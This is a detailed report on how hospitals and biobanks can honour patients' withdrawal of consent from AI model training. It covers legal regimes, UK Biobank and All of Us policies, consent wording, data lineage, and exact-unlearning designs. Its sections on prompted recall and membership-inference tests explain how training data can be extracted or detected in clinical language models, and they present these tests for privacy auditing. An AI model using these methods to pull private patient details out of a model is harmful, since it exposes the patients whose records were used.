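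| UK GDPR | Withdrawal or objection | As in the EU; the ICO expects few refusals | Possible; the ICO mentions retraining or deletion | As in the EU, with research defined to include commercial work |
| HIPAA | Written revocation of an authorisation | No new use or disclosure under it; no right to erasure | None | Action already taken in reliance; uses that need no authorisation; de-identified data |
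| Washington and California | Deletion request, or withdrawal of consent in Washington | Delete; in Washington also from backups and third parties | Washington's Act is silent; California counts AI systems that can output personal information | Most hospital records; data de-identified to HIPAA's standard |
| FTC orders | Unfair or deceptive conduct by a company | Delete the data named in the order | Yes, models derived from that data | No individual right; most non-profit hospitals outside its authority |
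| Australia's Privacy Act, as at the I-MED inquiry | Information no longer needed; no general right to erasure | Destroy or de-identify | Not decided | De-identified data |

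## What biobanks and research programmes promise people who withdraw

A hospital has some freedom to promise patients who withdraw more than the law requires. Biobanks have made such promises for decades. They collect samples and health records from volunteers, supply them to researchers around the world, and let the volunteers leave at any time. Hospitals can copy much of what biobanks promise, but biobanks have also made promises they could not be sure of keeping.

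### Levels of withdrawal

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 adults between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health through medical records since. Participants who want to leave can choose one of three levels of withdrawal: "no further contact", "no further access" or "no further use". At the first level, staff stop contacting the participant but continue to collect data from their health records. At the second, staff also stop collecting data, but researchers can still use what UK Biobank already has. At the third, UK Biobank destroys the participant's data and samples.

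All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, hopes to enrol at least a million people. According to a 2019 fact sheet from the programme, people who leave can either let researchers keep using their data and samples or make both unavailable for new studies. If they choose the second, the programme removes their data the next time it updates its database. It also promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to destroy samples within three months of a request. In *How can I leave the programme?*, Our Future Health, another large British programme, describes a similar pair of options.

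| Choice | Collects new data? | Uses old data in new research? | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, no further contact | Yes, from health records | Yes | Kept |
| UK Biobank, no further access | No | Yes | Kept |
| UK Biobank, no further use | No | No | Destroyed |
| All of Us, data stays available | No | Yes | Kept |
| All of Us, data made unavailable | No | Only to check past studies | Destroyed |
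| Our Future Health, partial | No | Yes | Kept |
| Our Future Health, full | No | No | Destroyed |

None of these choices undoes earlier research, but the programmes differ in how clearly they tell participants this. The All of Us Research Program warns in its consent form (2020) that it cannot get data back from researchers who already have it, and that it will supply a participant's old data to anyone who needs it to check a past study. It also keeps the participant's name and contact details to comply with research regulations. Our Future Health warns that it cannot remove people from earlier research, and that it keeps some data for auditing, archiving and troubleshooting. UK Biobank mentions no such limits in its description of "no further use".

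In a report on a data breach, UK Biobank (2026) counts about 2,000 full withdrawals since recruitment, only 0.4% of participants, and about 10,000 people who asked it to stop contacting them. Full withdrawals average roughly nine a month, close to the invented hospital group's ten, but UK Biobank has two and a half times as many people.

Withdrawals can rise far above the average after bad news. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that sellers on a Chinese consumer marketplace were offering its participants' de-identified data. By 22 May, a month after the news became public, 276 people had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed, most of them choosing "no further use". Earlier press stories about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and stories about researchers in China had led to 166. The hospital group should therefore expect many times its usual ten withdrawals in a bad month.

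### How a withdrawal reaches researchers' copies

For its first 12 years of supplying data, UK Biobank let approved researchers download it to their own computers. When participants withdrew, UK Biobank sent researchers a list of codes to delete and relied on them to do so. Since 2024, most new projects have had to work on a cloud platform run by the company DNAnexus, which gives UK Biobank more control.

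UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains how withdrawals are applied to research projects. Researchers could choose to apply them from October 2025, and DNAnexus began to enforce them on 1 April 2026. Researchers get at least two weeks' notice. They then lose access to the project's database and to any population-wide file that included the withdrawn participant until they complete an update. The process takes a day or two. It covers only files that UK Biobank supplied, so tables derived from those files and models trained on them are apparently not removed.

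About three weeks after enforcement began, UK Biobank suspended the whole platform because of the breach. The older downloads are a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and UK Biobank reports that about 700 with expired contracts have not confirmed deleting it. It therefore cannot be sure that those copies no longer contain data from people who chose "no further use".

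All of Us avoids much of this difficulty by keeping data on individuals inside its own platform. The All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026) bars researchers from downloading these data and requires them to select the newest version of the dataset when they set up a project. New projects therefore exclude people who have left. The version requirement applies only at setup, so a project that began before someone left can presumably keep using the version that includes them.

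### Terms for trained models

The big programmes' rules for models trained on their data are about leaks and do not mention participants who withdraw. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats the weights as the researcher's property. The researcher must send a copy to UK Biobank, which can pass it on to other approved researchers. The researcher may also share the trained model more widely, unless it could retrieve data on individual participants or generate equivalent data, "actual or synthetic".

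The AI model Delphi-2M is a useful test of these terms. A team led from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and the German Cancer Research Center published it in *Nature* in 2025. The model has the same type of architecture as GPT models, but its tokens are diagnoses and ages instead of words. The team trained it on the histories of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, then tested it unchanged on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark.

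Delphi-2M can also generate synthetic medical histories. Taken literally, UK Biobank's terms would therefore bar the team from sharing the trained model with people without approved access. The team could reply that invented histories are not equivalent to real ones because they belong to no real person. Whether that is right depends on how closely the output can resemble a real participant's history, which memorisation tests could measure.

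If a participant whose history helped train Delphi-2M chose "no further use" after the 2026 breach, UK Biobank would destroy its data on that person, and DNAnexus would remove the files containing that data from projects on the platform. The model's weights would stay the same, and UK Biobank's terms for AI models would not oblige the team to retrain it. If the 158 people who confirmed their withdrawals were typical participants, about 125 of them would be in the training data. Retraining would cost little, because Delphi-2M has about 2 million weights and is thousands of times smaller than the hospital group's model. It would be harder to replace every copy, including UK Biobank's own and presumably one in Denmark.

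UK Biobank's oversight committee has since acknowledged "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. The committee wants an expedited review.

American terms are stricter. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes the weights of generative models as derivatives of the restricted genomic data used to train them. Researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. In a separate request for public comment, NIH described this as a temporary pause, adopted because generative models may memorise and leak data. The All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions* bans the export of any model trained on data about individuals. UK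 LLC (2026), which links data from long-running British studies, also does not let any AI model leave its research environment.

These rules would make withdrawal easier to honour, although NIH and UK LLC did not write them for people who withdraw. If a model cannot leave one platform, the operator can find every copy, and a model that researchers must delete when their project closes will not retain a former participant's data indefinitely. A hospital can keep all copies of its model's weights on its own systems, but it cannot adopt the deletion rule for a model it means to run for years.

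### Why trials keep the data of people who leave

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, requires more data to be kept than any biobank does. Under its 2008 guidance, data collected before a participant leaves a clinical trial must stay in the trial's database, and the consent form may not offer to remove it. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded research, issued guidance in 2010 that lets researchers keep and analyse data they have already collected, within the approved study plan. Where the FDA's rules do not apply, researchers may instead destroy it if the participant asks.

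The FDA's main reason for retaining data from people who withdraw is to avoid bias, because people do not leave trials at random. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and ten develop liver damage. Six of those ten withdraw in anger and demand that the researchers delete their data. The measured rate of liver damage would fall from 10% to about 4% (4 of 94), and doctors would prescribe the drug thinking it less than half as dangerous as it is.

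This argument applies only weakly to a model in daily use. Patients who had a bad experience may well be more likely to withdraw from the hospital group's model too. But even in the worst case for a model that predicts readmission, where 15% of the group's 200,000 patients were readmitted and all 600 people who withdraw over five years came from that 15%, the rate in the remaining data would be 14.7%. A shift that small would be hard to notice, although losing even a few patients with a rare disease could matter.

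Trial data and training data also serve different purposes. If part of a trial's data disappears, nobody can repeat the measurement on the same patients, whereas a hospital can test a retrained model on new patients next month. The FDA's reasoning does apply to the evidence that a model is safe. If the group ran a trial of its model on the wards and some participants left, it would have good reason to keep their results in the trial's records, but that would not justify keeping their notes in the training data.

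### Foresight and the missing consent

The promises above all assume that participants were first asked for consent. Nobody asked the 57 million people whose NHS records were used to train the model Foresight. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment on about 10 billion health events recorded between 2018 and 2023. They relied on special arrangements for COVID-19 research, so patients had no consent to withdraw.

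Patients had two opt-outs, which covered less than many people would assume. The opt-out that patients register with their GP practice kept only their GP data out of Foresight. The national data opt-out is meant to keep confidential patient information out of research and planning, but NHS England does not apply it to data it regards as de-identified, so it had no effect on Foresight.

A joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners raised the objections after learning of the project from the press. GPs had agreed to supply records for pandemic research, and the committee questioned whether that agreement covered training a general model of future illness. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England defended its safeguards. The project was paused in June 2025, which is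 its last known status.

The GPs had a strong case on trust, whatever the legal position. De-identification and a secure environment protect patients against leaks, but they don't address objections to the project's purpose. Pausing the project doesn't address them either, because the model's weights stay the same. If the project restarts with the same model, it will be using one trained on the records of people who have since opted out.

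### Broad, dynamic and community consent

UK Biobank and All of Us rely on broad consent, in which people agree once to many future studies that nobody can yet describe. All of Us tells participants that they cannot choose which studies use their data. Broad consent is cheap to run and makes long-term research possible, but it works poorly for people who object to only one use. None of UK Biobank's withdrawal levels fits a participant who dislikes AI but is happy to help cancer research, so that person must either stay in every study or leave them all.

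Dynamic consent lets people make separate choices and change them later, usually on a website. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, Italy, has worked this way since 2011. The hospital group could put three switches in its patient portal, for training, retrieval, and the use of the model in the patient's own care. Each training run would then start from a dated list of everyone who had the training switch on.

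The switches would make more work for the group. Withdrawing would take seconds instead of a letter, so more people would probably do it, and some would change their minds twice. If a patient switches off consent to training after a run has finished, the group faces the same removal problem as it would with a letter. Dynamic consent gives patients a better choice before training, but it doesn't give the hospital a new way to remove their data afterwards.

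Some data belongs, in a sense, to a community as well as to individuals. Outsiders have misused the data of many Indigenous peoples. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, but researchers at Arizona State University also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In a 2010 settlement, the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples.

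The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which an international Indigenous network published in 2019, address such cases. Porter and colleagues describe how they could apply if an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community withdrew its approval for a diabetes-risk model trained on data it governs. The hospital might have a duty to act under a research agreement or an ethics approval, even where privacy law gives no individual a claim. It cannot return the model's weights as the university returned the blood, and it may have to remove the influence of a whole community or site from the model.

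If a community of 3,000 patients withdrew (another invented figure), the hospital group would have to remove 1.5% of its training data at once, five times as much as in five years of individual withdrawals. The records would also resemble each other, so the model could lose much of what it had learned about that community. The group would need to know in advance which records the community governs. It should also agree with the community on what happens if a member wants their own data to stay, because the member's consent would then conflict with the community's authority.

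### Consent wording that a hospital can keep to

The consent form for All of Us is a good model of style, with short sentences and a plain statement of what the programme cannot get back. A form for the hospital group's model might read:

> We would like to use your medical notes to train a computer model that helps our staff write summaries. The model learns from many patients' notes and may keep some details from a single patient's. You can say no, or change your mind at any time, without giving a reason, and this will not affect your medical care. If you change your mind, we will leave your notes out of all new training from that day and delete the training copy within [one month]. We will keep your medical record, because we need it to treat you. The model we are using on that day will already have learned from your notes. Our staff will keep using it until we replace it, within [three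 months], with one trained without your notes. We cannot change research we have already published, or undo anything the old model has already been used for. The new model may still get some things right about you, because it learned them from other patients. This form is only about training, so you can tell us separately if you do not want staff to use the model in your care.

The group should fill in the brackets only after rehearsing a withdrawal from start to finish and timing it. If the group gives partners copies of the model, the form should name those partners and state whether their contracts require them to replace their copies too.

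A hospital that uses a vendor's model may be unable to replace it, and would then have to swap the fourth paragraph for a blunter sentence: "We cannot remove what the model has already learned from your notes." Some patients will refuse to sign because of it, but it is better for them to refuse before training than to discover the limit when they try to withdraw.

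## Tracing a patient's data and testing what the model remembers

A hospital that has promised to replace its model within three months must first find everything the patient's notes went into. Porter and colleagues propose an eight-step pathway for this work. If the church organist withdrew from training at the invented hospital group, her request would go through it like this:

1. Intake: staff log her letter, check that the sender has authority to make the request, and record what she wants removed.
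2. Impact mapping: they find every model and service that her notes reached, using lineage records and a registry of model versions.
3. Containment: the group decides whether to keep running the current model in the meantime, restrict it, return to an earlier version or switch it off.
4. Approval: a named body decides how sure the group must be that the removal worked, how long the model may be out of service and how much performance it may lose.
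5. Method choice: developers choose between retraining and editing the weights, and write down their reasons.
6. Execution: they freeze the current model as a baseline, make the change in a controlled environment and record which notes they set out to remove.
7. Validation: they run tests that the group fixed in advance, and roll back or escalate if the new model fails.
8. Deployment: staff update the registry and the audit log, tell clinicians what changed, watch for drift in performance and close the case.

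With ten letters a month, staff can take the first three steps for each patient and the other five once per batch. Rolling back is awkward because the old version still contains the organist's data. If the new model fails its tests, the group may have to either break its promise to her or run no model at all.

### Requests that get lost at intake

The pathway works only if the letter arrives. Rosenblat found three uses of patient data in the terms of University Hospitals, a large non-profit system in Ohio. The hospital would share records through Care Everywhere, a network belonging to the records company Epic, and through CliniSync, an Ohio exchange for information such as lab results. It would also own any photos, audio or video it took of patients, and could use them for any lawful purpose.

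The hospital told patients that they could opt out of or refuse each use. Rosenblat needed 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas to learn how to do so. Forms and websites lacked basic contact details, customer service did not reply, and the hospital would not follow its own policy on refusing photos and recordings.

Leaving both exchanges would still not withdraw a patient from AI training, because the exchanges only pass records between institutions. Other hospitals' opt-outs are just as narrow. According to UConn Health's *Tools for Sharing Your Medical Records* (2023), leaving Care Everywhere does not affect the hospital's right to share data lawfully by other means. UR Medicine's *Care Everywhere Refusal (“Opt-out”)*, a form patients must mail in, warns that data already shared or received will stay where it is.

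Staff can also record a refusal wrongly. Rosenblat had refused to let Phreesia, a company that handles patient forms, use health data for marketing, and had kept proof. Phreesia insisted that Rosenblat had consented and took 81 days to admit its mistake. A similar error in a hospital's training records would put a patient who had refused into the next dataset, and the records would wrongly show that she had agreed.

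*All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (Rosenblat, 2026) reports that opting out was sometimes simple at the 25 clinics and hospitals where the reporter registered. But an earlier investigation by The Markup (2026) describes a telehealth appointment in which the design of the sign-up process pushed patients into sharing data, although the privacy form promised an opt-out. These examples may not be representative. Still, a hospital may receive few withdrawals because it has made them difficult, so the hypothetical group should not treat its ten withdrawals a month as a measure of how many patients object.

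The group could avoid most of this with one address for all withdrawals and a short script for receptionists. They would ask whether the patient wants to stop future training, remove what the model has already learned from their data, receive care without the model, or some combination. Staff should record the date the letter arrives and ask for proof of identity only if they have reason to doubt who sent it. The CNIL allows such requests only where the doubt is reasonable, so a French hospital could hardly require notarized proof of identity from every patient.

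### Finding every copy

Impact mapping depends on lineage, the record of which data went into which dataset, model version and service. The group could keep most of it in three tables. The first would list the code of every note in each training extract (the copy of the records that developers train on). The second would list the extract and starting weights that each training run used, and the third would list the model version each hospital runs. At NYU's average of about 15 notes per patient, the first table would need about 3 million rows for an extract covering 200,000 patients, which is small for a hospital database.

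Porter and colleagues report that most health systems lack robust data lineage tools even for conventional analytics. They warn that missing a single copy of a patient's data leaves some of its influence on the model in place.

In an invented example, a search for the organist's data might find 14 notes in the March extract and 35 questions and answers that the developer generated from them. The developer trained adapter 4 on that extract. The developer then trained adapters 5 and 6 on later extracts without her notes, but started both from adapter 4's weights, so staff should list them too.

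Experiments support listing these later versions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, a study led from Yale, examined Meditron-7B, a model already trained on medical literature and clinical guidelines. The researchers compared the passages it reproduced word for word before and after further fine-tuning on exam questions. With long prompts from the guidelines, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that either one did. For research abstracts, the overlap was between 50% and 76%. These were public texts, not patient notes, but the result suggests that later training on clean data doesn't by itself remove old data from a model.

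| Place | What staff look for | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training extracts | The patient's notes and any examples derived from them | Derived examples may no longer carry the patient's code |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Software saves them automatically, and someone may restart training from one |
| Adapters | Every adapter trained on an affected extract, and its descendants | The files are small and easy to copy between sites |
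| Retrieval indexes | Passages from the notes and the numbers computed from them | Restoring a backup can bring deleted entries back |
| Prompt logs | Prompts and responses about the patient | A summary may lack the patient's name or number |
| Synthetic data | Invented notes from a model that learned from the patient's | Nothing links an invented note to a real person |
| Models trained on the model's outputs | Smaller or newer models that learned from its summaries | Another team may own them |
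| Vendors' copies | Extracts, logs and weights held elsewhere | Only the vendor can search them |

Synthetic notes are the hardest of these to search. The organist's patient number will not be in them, so staff can only look for unusual details such as "organ pipes". If they find that phrase in a synthetic note, the model probably copied it from hers. If they don't, her notes may still have influenced the synthetic data in ways no search can find. They may also have influenced a second model trained on the first one's summaries, and a search could miss that too. The group should at least list such models so that somebody decides what to do about them.

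A search by patient number also misses mentions of the patient in other people's charts. Her daughter's notes might read "mother is a church organist with lead poisoning". Deleting that line is awkward because the chart belongs to the daughter, who has not withdrawn her consent. If someone finds the line, the group could remove it from the training copy and keep the rest of the chart.

### Keeping the patient out of the next extract

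The organist's treatment record stays in the hospital's main system, so her notes will come back in the next training extract unless the exclusion list (or suppression list) blocks them. The list can fail in several ways. Withdrawals arrive between extraction and training, so the software should check the list at both points. The list can also miss patients whose two record numbers staff later merge. If the group moves to a new records system and renumbers everyone, the old list will match nobody, and every patient who withdrew will reappear without any error message. The same list should apply to logs, derived examples and anything staff restore from a backup.

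As a safeguard, the group can create a fictional patient, add that patient to the suppression list and check that no extract includes them. To suppress a real patient's records, the group must keep a little data about her for as long as it trains models. A code, a date and the scope of her request are enough, and the group should tell her that it keeps them.

### When a vendor holds the weights

If the group bought access to a vendor's model instead, it could not inspect the weights. Porter and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask the vendor for signed statements or technical evidence that it can honour deletion requests. They add that vendors update such models continuously, often in ways that hospitals can only partly see.

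The group would still know some things from its own systems. Its export logs would show which notes it sent and when, and it could put prompts to the model and read the answers. But it could not tell whether an old checkpoint survives on the vendor's servers, or whether the vendor trained on the prompts that clinicians typed. It has to secure answers to these questions in the contract. Porter and colleagues list seven minimum requirements for buyers:

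- traceability, meaning a manifest of the training datasets that records consent and licences and links each dataset to model versions
- a registry of saved versions, with their settings and validation reports, and a way to roll back
- agreed triggers for removal, such as withdrawal, an expired licence, evidence of bias or a change in guidelines
- a declared method of removal and the level of assurance it aims for
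- tests of accuracy, calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates), subgroups and, where feasible, privacy
- logs that staff can add to but not alter, and release notes for clinicians
- deadlines, acceptance thresholds, criteria for rolling back and a route for escalating problems

The first requirement needs to be more specific for withdrawals. A manifest that lists "hospital notes, 2015 to 2025" would satisfy it but would not help anyone find the organist's notes. The group should ask the vendor to keep the code of each note and a list of every model version trained on that note. Without these records, a vendor's attestation has little evidence behind it.

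### How recall and membership tests work

Once staff know that the model trained on the organist's notes, they can test what it retained by querying it, as the CNIL recommends for generative models. Testers should switch retrieval off first. Otherwise the software will look up her chart and quote from it, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the details came from the model's weights.

In a prompted recall test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a training note and compares its continuation with the real one. Researchers often count a note as memorised if the model reproduces at least 30 consecutive tokens. This strict rule avoids false alarms but misses short notes, such as the organist's, which is only about 25 tokens long. A better test for her note would be to give the model "stripping lead paint from" a hundred times and count how often it continues with "organ pipes".

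A membership test needs no generated text. The tester feeds in a whole note and reads off the probability that the model assigned to each token. One simple score is the average of their logarithms:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens. A score closer to zero means that the text surprised the model less. Models tend to score higher on text from their training data, so a tester can set a cut-off and flag every note above it. To choose the cut-off, they score notes that were certainly not in training and accept, say, a 1% false-alarm rate.

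Researchers usually summarise how well such a test works in two numbers. One is the share of training notes it detects at that false-alarm rate. The other is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random training note scores higher than a random outside note. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Averaging token likelihoods over a whole note can hide evidence that a model trained on it, because any clinical model assigns a high likelihood to phrases such as "Allergic to penicillin". Some tests therefore average only the least likely tokens. In the organist's note, these would include "organ pipes", whose likelihood should differ most between a model trained on her note and one that was not.

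Good lineage records show whether a patient's notes were in the training data, so a hospital that has them does not need a membership test to find out. The test is more useful when those records are missing, or as a rough measure of how strongly the notes affected the model. It requires token probabilities, which some vendors do not return. If a vendor returns only text, the hospital can only test recall by prompting the model to reproduce the notes.

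### Telling recall from medical knowledge

A model can correctly guess something private about a patient whose data it was never trained on. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on EHRMamba2, a model that reads and generates sequences of medical codes instead of text. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified dataset from a Boston hospital. The researchers gave it the start of a patient's history, without any code directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations included the condition.

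The model flagged nobody when it received only the patient's age. When it received the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, and 72% of them had one. Some of its predictions matched ordinary medical reasoning, such as HIV for a patient whose record showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. It is harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and gone home soon afterwards.

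Tonekaboni and colleagues investigated such cases by changing the patient's age and running the prompt again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorised one patient's data. In the two cases they illustrate, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model was relying on a general pattern. However, the test would miss memorisation triggered by an unusual sequence of codes, because changing the age would not affect the prediction.

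Comparing training patients with patients outside the training data is more reliable. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and excluded others from training. They chose 300 patients with depression from each group and prompted the model with the shortest opening that matched only one patient in the training data. The best version of the model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. For patients with no depression diagnosis, the rates were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model was therefore somewhat better than chance at predicting who had depression, but no better for patients it had trained on.

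The researchers also asked the model to reconstruct 100 codes from the middle of each patient's history. It did better with more context for both groups of patients. With long prompts, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on the others, and only this small gap suggests memorisation. Accuracy on training patients alone would have greatly overstated how much the model had memorised.

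In their cleanest test, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history before training another copy of the model. A model can't predict a random label from medical knowledge, so one that does better than chance must have retained something about individual patients. The model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUC of 0.549 and was at chance for everyone else. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

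The invented group cannot plant labels in a model it has already trained. It could instead split its patients randomly into two halves and train a reference adapter on each, using about as much compute in total as one full training run. Each patient would then be missing from one adapter. If the adapter trained on the organist's notes answers "organ pipes" far more often than the other, the difference must come mostly from those notes. This only approximates Feldman's measure of memorisation, because one pair of models can also differ by chance.

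### How much clinical language models memorise

Early tests were fairly reassuring. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model than today's, on clinical notes and then tried to extract patient details from it. Simple probes recovered little, but the researchers warned that stronger attacks might recover more.

The Yale-led study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, has more worrying results from newer models. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the size the invented group uses, to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records. They left names and dates in the records so that they could see what leaked. For one of the models, the share of records in which it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens was:

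| Length of prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

In the "before" column, a model that had never trained on these records still matched 7% of them when the prompt was long, probably because clinical notes repeat so many stock phrases. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may also come from the model learning the hospital's house style rather than anything about a patient. Stock phrases and house style are less likely to explain the 50-token results.

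The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 personal identifiers that the researchers confirmed were in the original notes: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some may be chance matches, since ages and the names of busy doctors recur across many notes. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use and remarks about relatives. De-identification would have missed many of these.

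Stopping training early would not have avoided the problem. Memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the model's diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh. Stopping before memorisation rose would have left the model less accurate.

Membership tests suggest a smaller risk. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The AUC was 0.539, where 0.5 is chance. With the cut-off set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the test flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. This gives about 146 correct flags and 100 false ones, so about 59% of flags were correct. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, which suggests that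 an attacker wouldn't need the exact text to get this weak signal.

Scores from membership inference tests depend heavily on the data and the method. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a simple probability test detected 4% of training records from one medical dataset and 27% from another, with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and false-alarm rate. With a closely related model, one method detected 1% of the training records in the second dataset and another detected 41%. A vendor who reports a single low score may have chosen a weak test.

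Stibbe and colleagues found much less memorisation than the Yale researchers, partly because their model was about 160 times smaller, learned from codes instead of free text, and was trained on data from over 20 times as many patients. Larger models generally memorise more, and a sentence about organ pipes is more distinctive than a diagnosis code. The invented group combines a large model and free text with data from 200,000 patients, so its memorisation rate could be anywhere between the two, and the group will have to measure it.

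### Which patients are most exposed

A membership test that performs poorly on average can still put a small number of people at serious risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test identifies 2% of 200,000 training patients with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, but it would expose 4,000 people.

Real models seem to show this pattern. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites a large audit of medical imaging models in which the risk was concentrated in a tail of patients and grew with model capacity. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which patients from under-represented groups carried a disproportionate share of the risk and membership tests were almost perfect for some individuals.

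Models tend to memorise the unusual records of patients with rare diseases, who are also easier to identify. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with diagnoses and procedures that appeared only once in its training data. Two of these prompts led to worrying predictions of sensitive conditions, but both contained a code that pointed to the condition, so the predictions may not have come from memorisation. The researchers also recommend separate tests for patients over 85, who made up only about 5% of the dataset and are easier to identify.

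Repetition is the other main risk, because clinicians often copy yesterday's note, change a line or two and save it as today's. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that standard methods of removing duplicates miss near-copies. If a patient stayed for ten days and each day's note was a light edit of the last, the nine near-copies could have the effect of about seven exact ones. A patient with a common illness and a long stay may be more exposed than the organist with her single odd note.

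The group could use these findings to decide whom to test first each month. Patients with rare diagnoses, long stays or many near-identical notes should come before someone with two routine visits. Testers should also use longer prompts for patients whose colleagues, relatives or others are likely to know their histories, since models usually output more memorized text when given more context.

Memorisation can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of several large datasets of heart tracings, chest X-rays and health records. For patients' later visits, they compared predictions from models trained on the same patient's earlier data with predictions from models that had not seen it. Most predictions barely changed, but a few shifted by more than 70 percentage points. When a patient returned with a new condition, models trained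 on their old records were more likely to miss it. Those models also looked better than they were when the patient's condition had not changed.

These models assigned diagnoses and did not write text, and Knolle and colleagues stress that the harm was found in simulations. They expect a similar effect in language models but have not tested it. If they are right, a model trained on the organist's records of lead poisoning might favour that diagnosis again when she comes back with gallstones. Doctors could avoid this by not using the model on patients whose records it was trained on, but they would need to know who those patients are, and that is usually not possible with de-identified training data.

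## Designing models so that a patient's data can be removed exactly

If the invented hospital group retrains its model without the church organist's notes, it doesn't need to know how much the old model memorised, because the new model was never trained on those notes. Several designs reduce the computation needed for this exact removal, but a developer has to build them in before training starts.

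### Retraining on a schedule

The group can retrain without a special architecture. It removes the data of every patient who has withdrawn, then fine-tunes the published base model again with the same training script and settings. Porter and colleagues call this the strongest practical guarantee, but say it can take days or weeks of computing for a large model.

The group would pay less because it repeats only the fine-tuning. NYU Langone's notes averaged about 440 tokens each, so 200,000 patients with 15 notes apiece come to about 1.3 billion tokens. If cost rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, NYU's $180,000 for 1 billion parameters and 707 billion tokens implies about $2,700 for one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over the group's notes, and about $8,000 for three. Retraining every two months, with three passes each time, would then cost roughly $50,000 a year, and testing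 the six new versions on the wards might well cost more. This estimate is very rough, and each retraining would cost over $200,000 if the group's charts were as long as those in the Stanford sample.

Retraining without the patient's notes loses no accuracy beyond what those notes contributed. The new fine-tuned weights contain nothing from the notes, provided that staff found every copy.

A developer can also make retraining reproducible. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method in which the software saves checkpoints and logs the records in each small batch, the random seed and the learning rate. To remove a patient, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before her first record and replays the rest of the run, replacing her records with blanks that have no effect. X removed a random 5% of records from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and every number in the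 result matched a separate run with the same blanks.

Replay saves little work when the notes to be removed are scattered through the training run. If ten patients with 15 notes each withdraw consent, the first of their 150 notes would appear, on average, less than 1% of the way in, so the developer would replay nearly everything. The developer must also have kept the log from the first training run, and X tested the method only on single processors with fixed software. The group might still want the log as evidence that a run left a patient's notes out.

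### Sharded training

Sharding limits how much of the system a withdrawal affects. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, independently of the others. To answer a question, the software runs all the models and combines their outputs. It can take a vote on a label such as a diagnosis code, or average the models' next-token probabilities when generating text. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held her notes, without them.

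All of a patient's notes have to be in the same shard. If the group scattered its notes at random over 20 shards, a patient with 15 notes would have notes in about 11 of them, and a patient with 400 would almost certainly have notes in all 20. The group should therefore assign shards by patient, and put any questions and answers derived from a chart in the same shard as the chart.

Suppose that there are S shards and k patients withdraw, each equally likely to be in any shard. A given shard escapes one withdrawal with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all k with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

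S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

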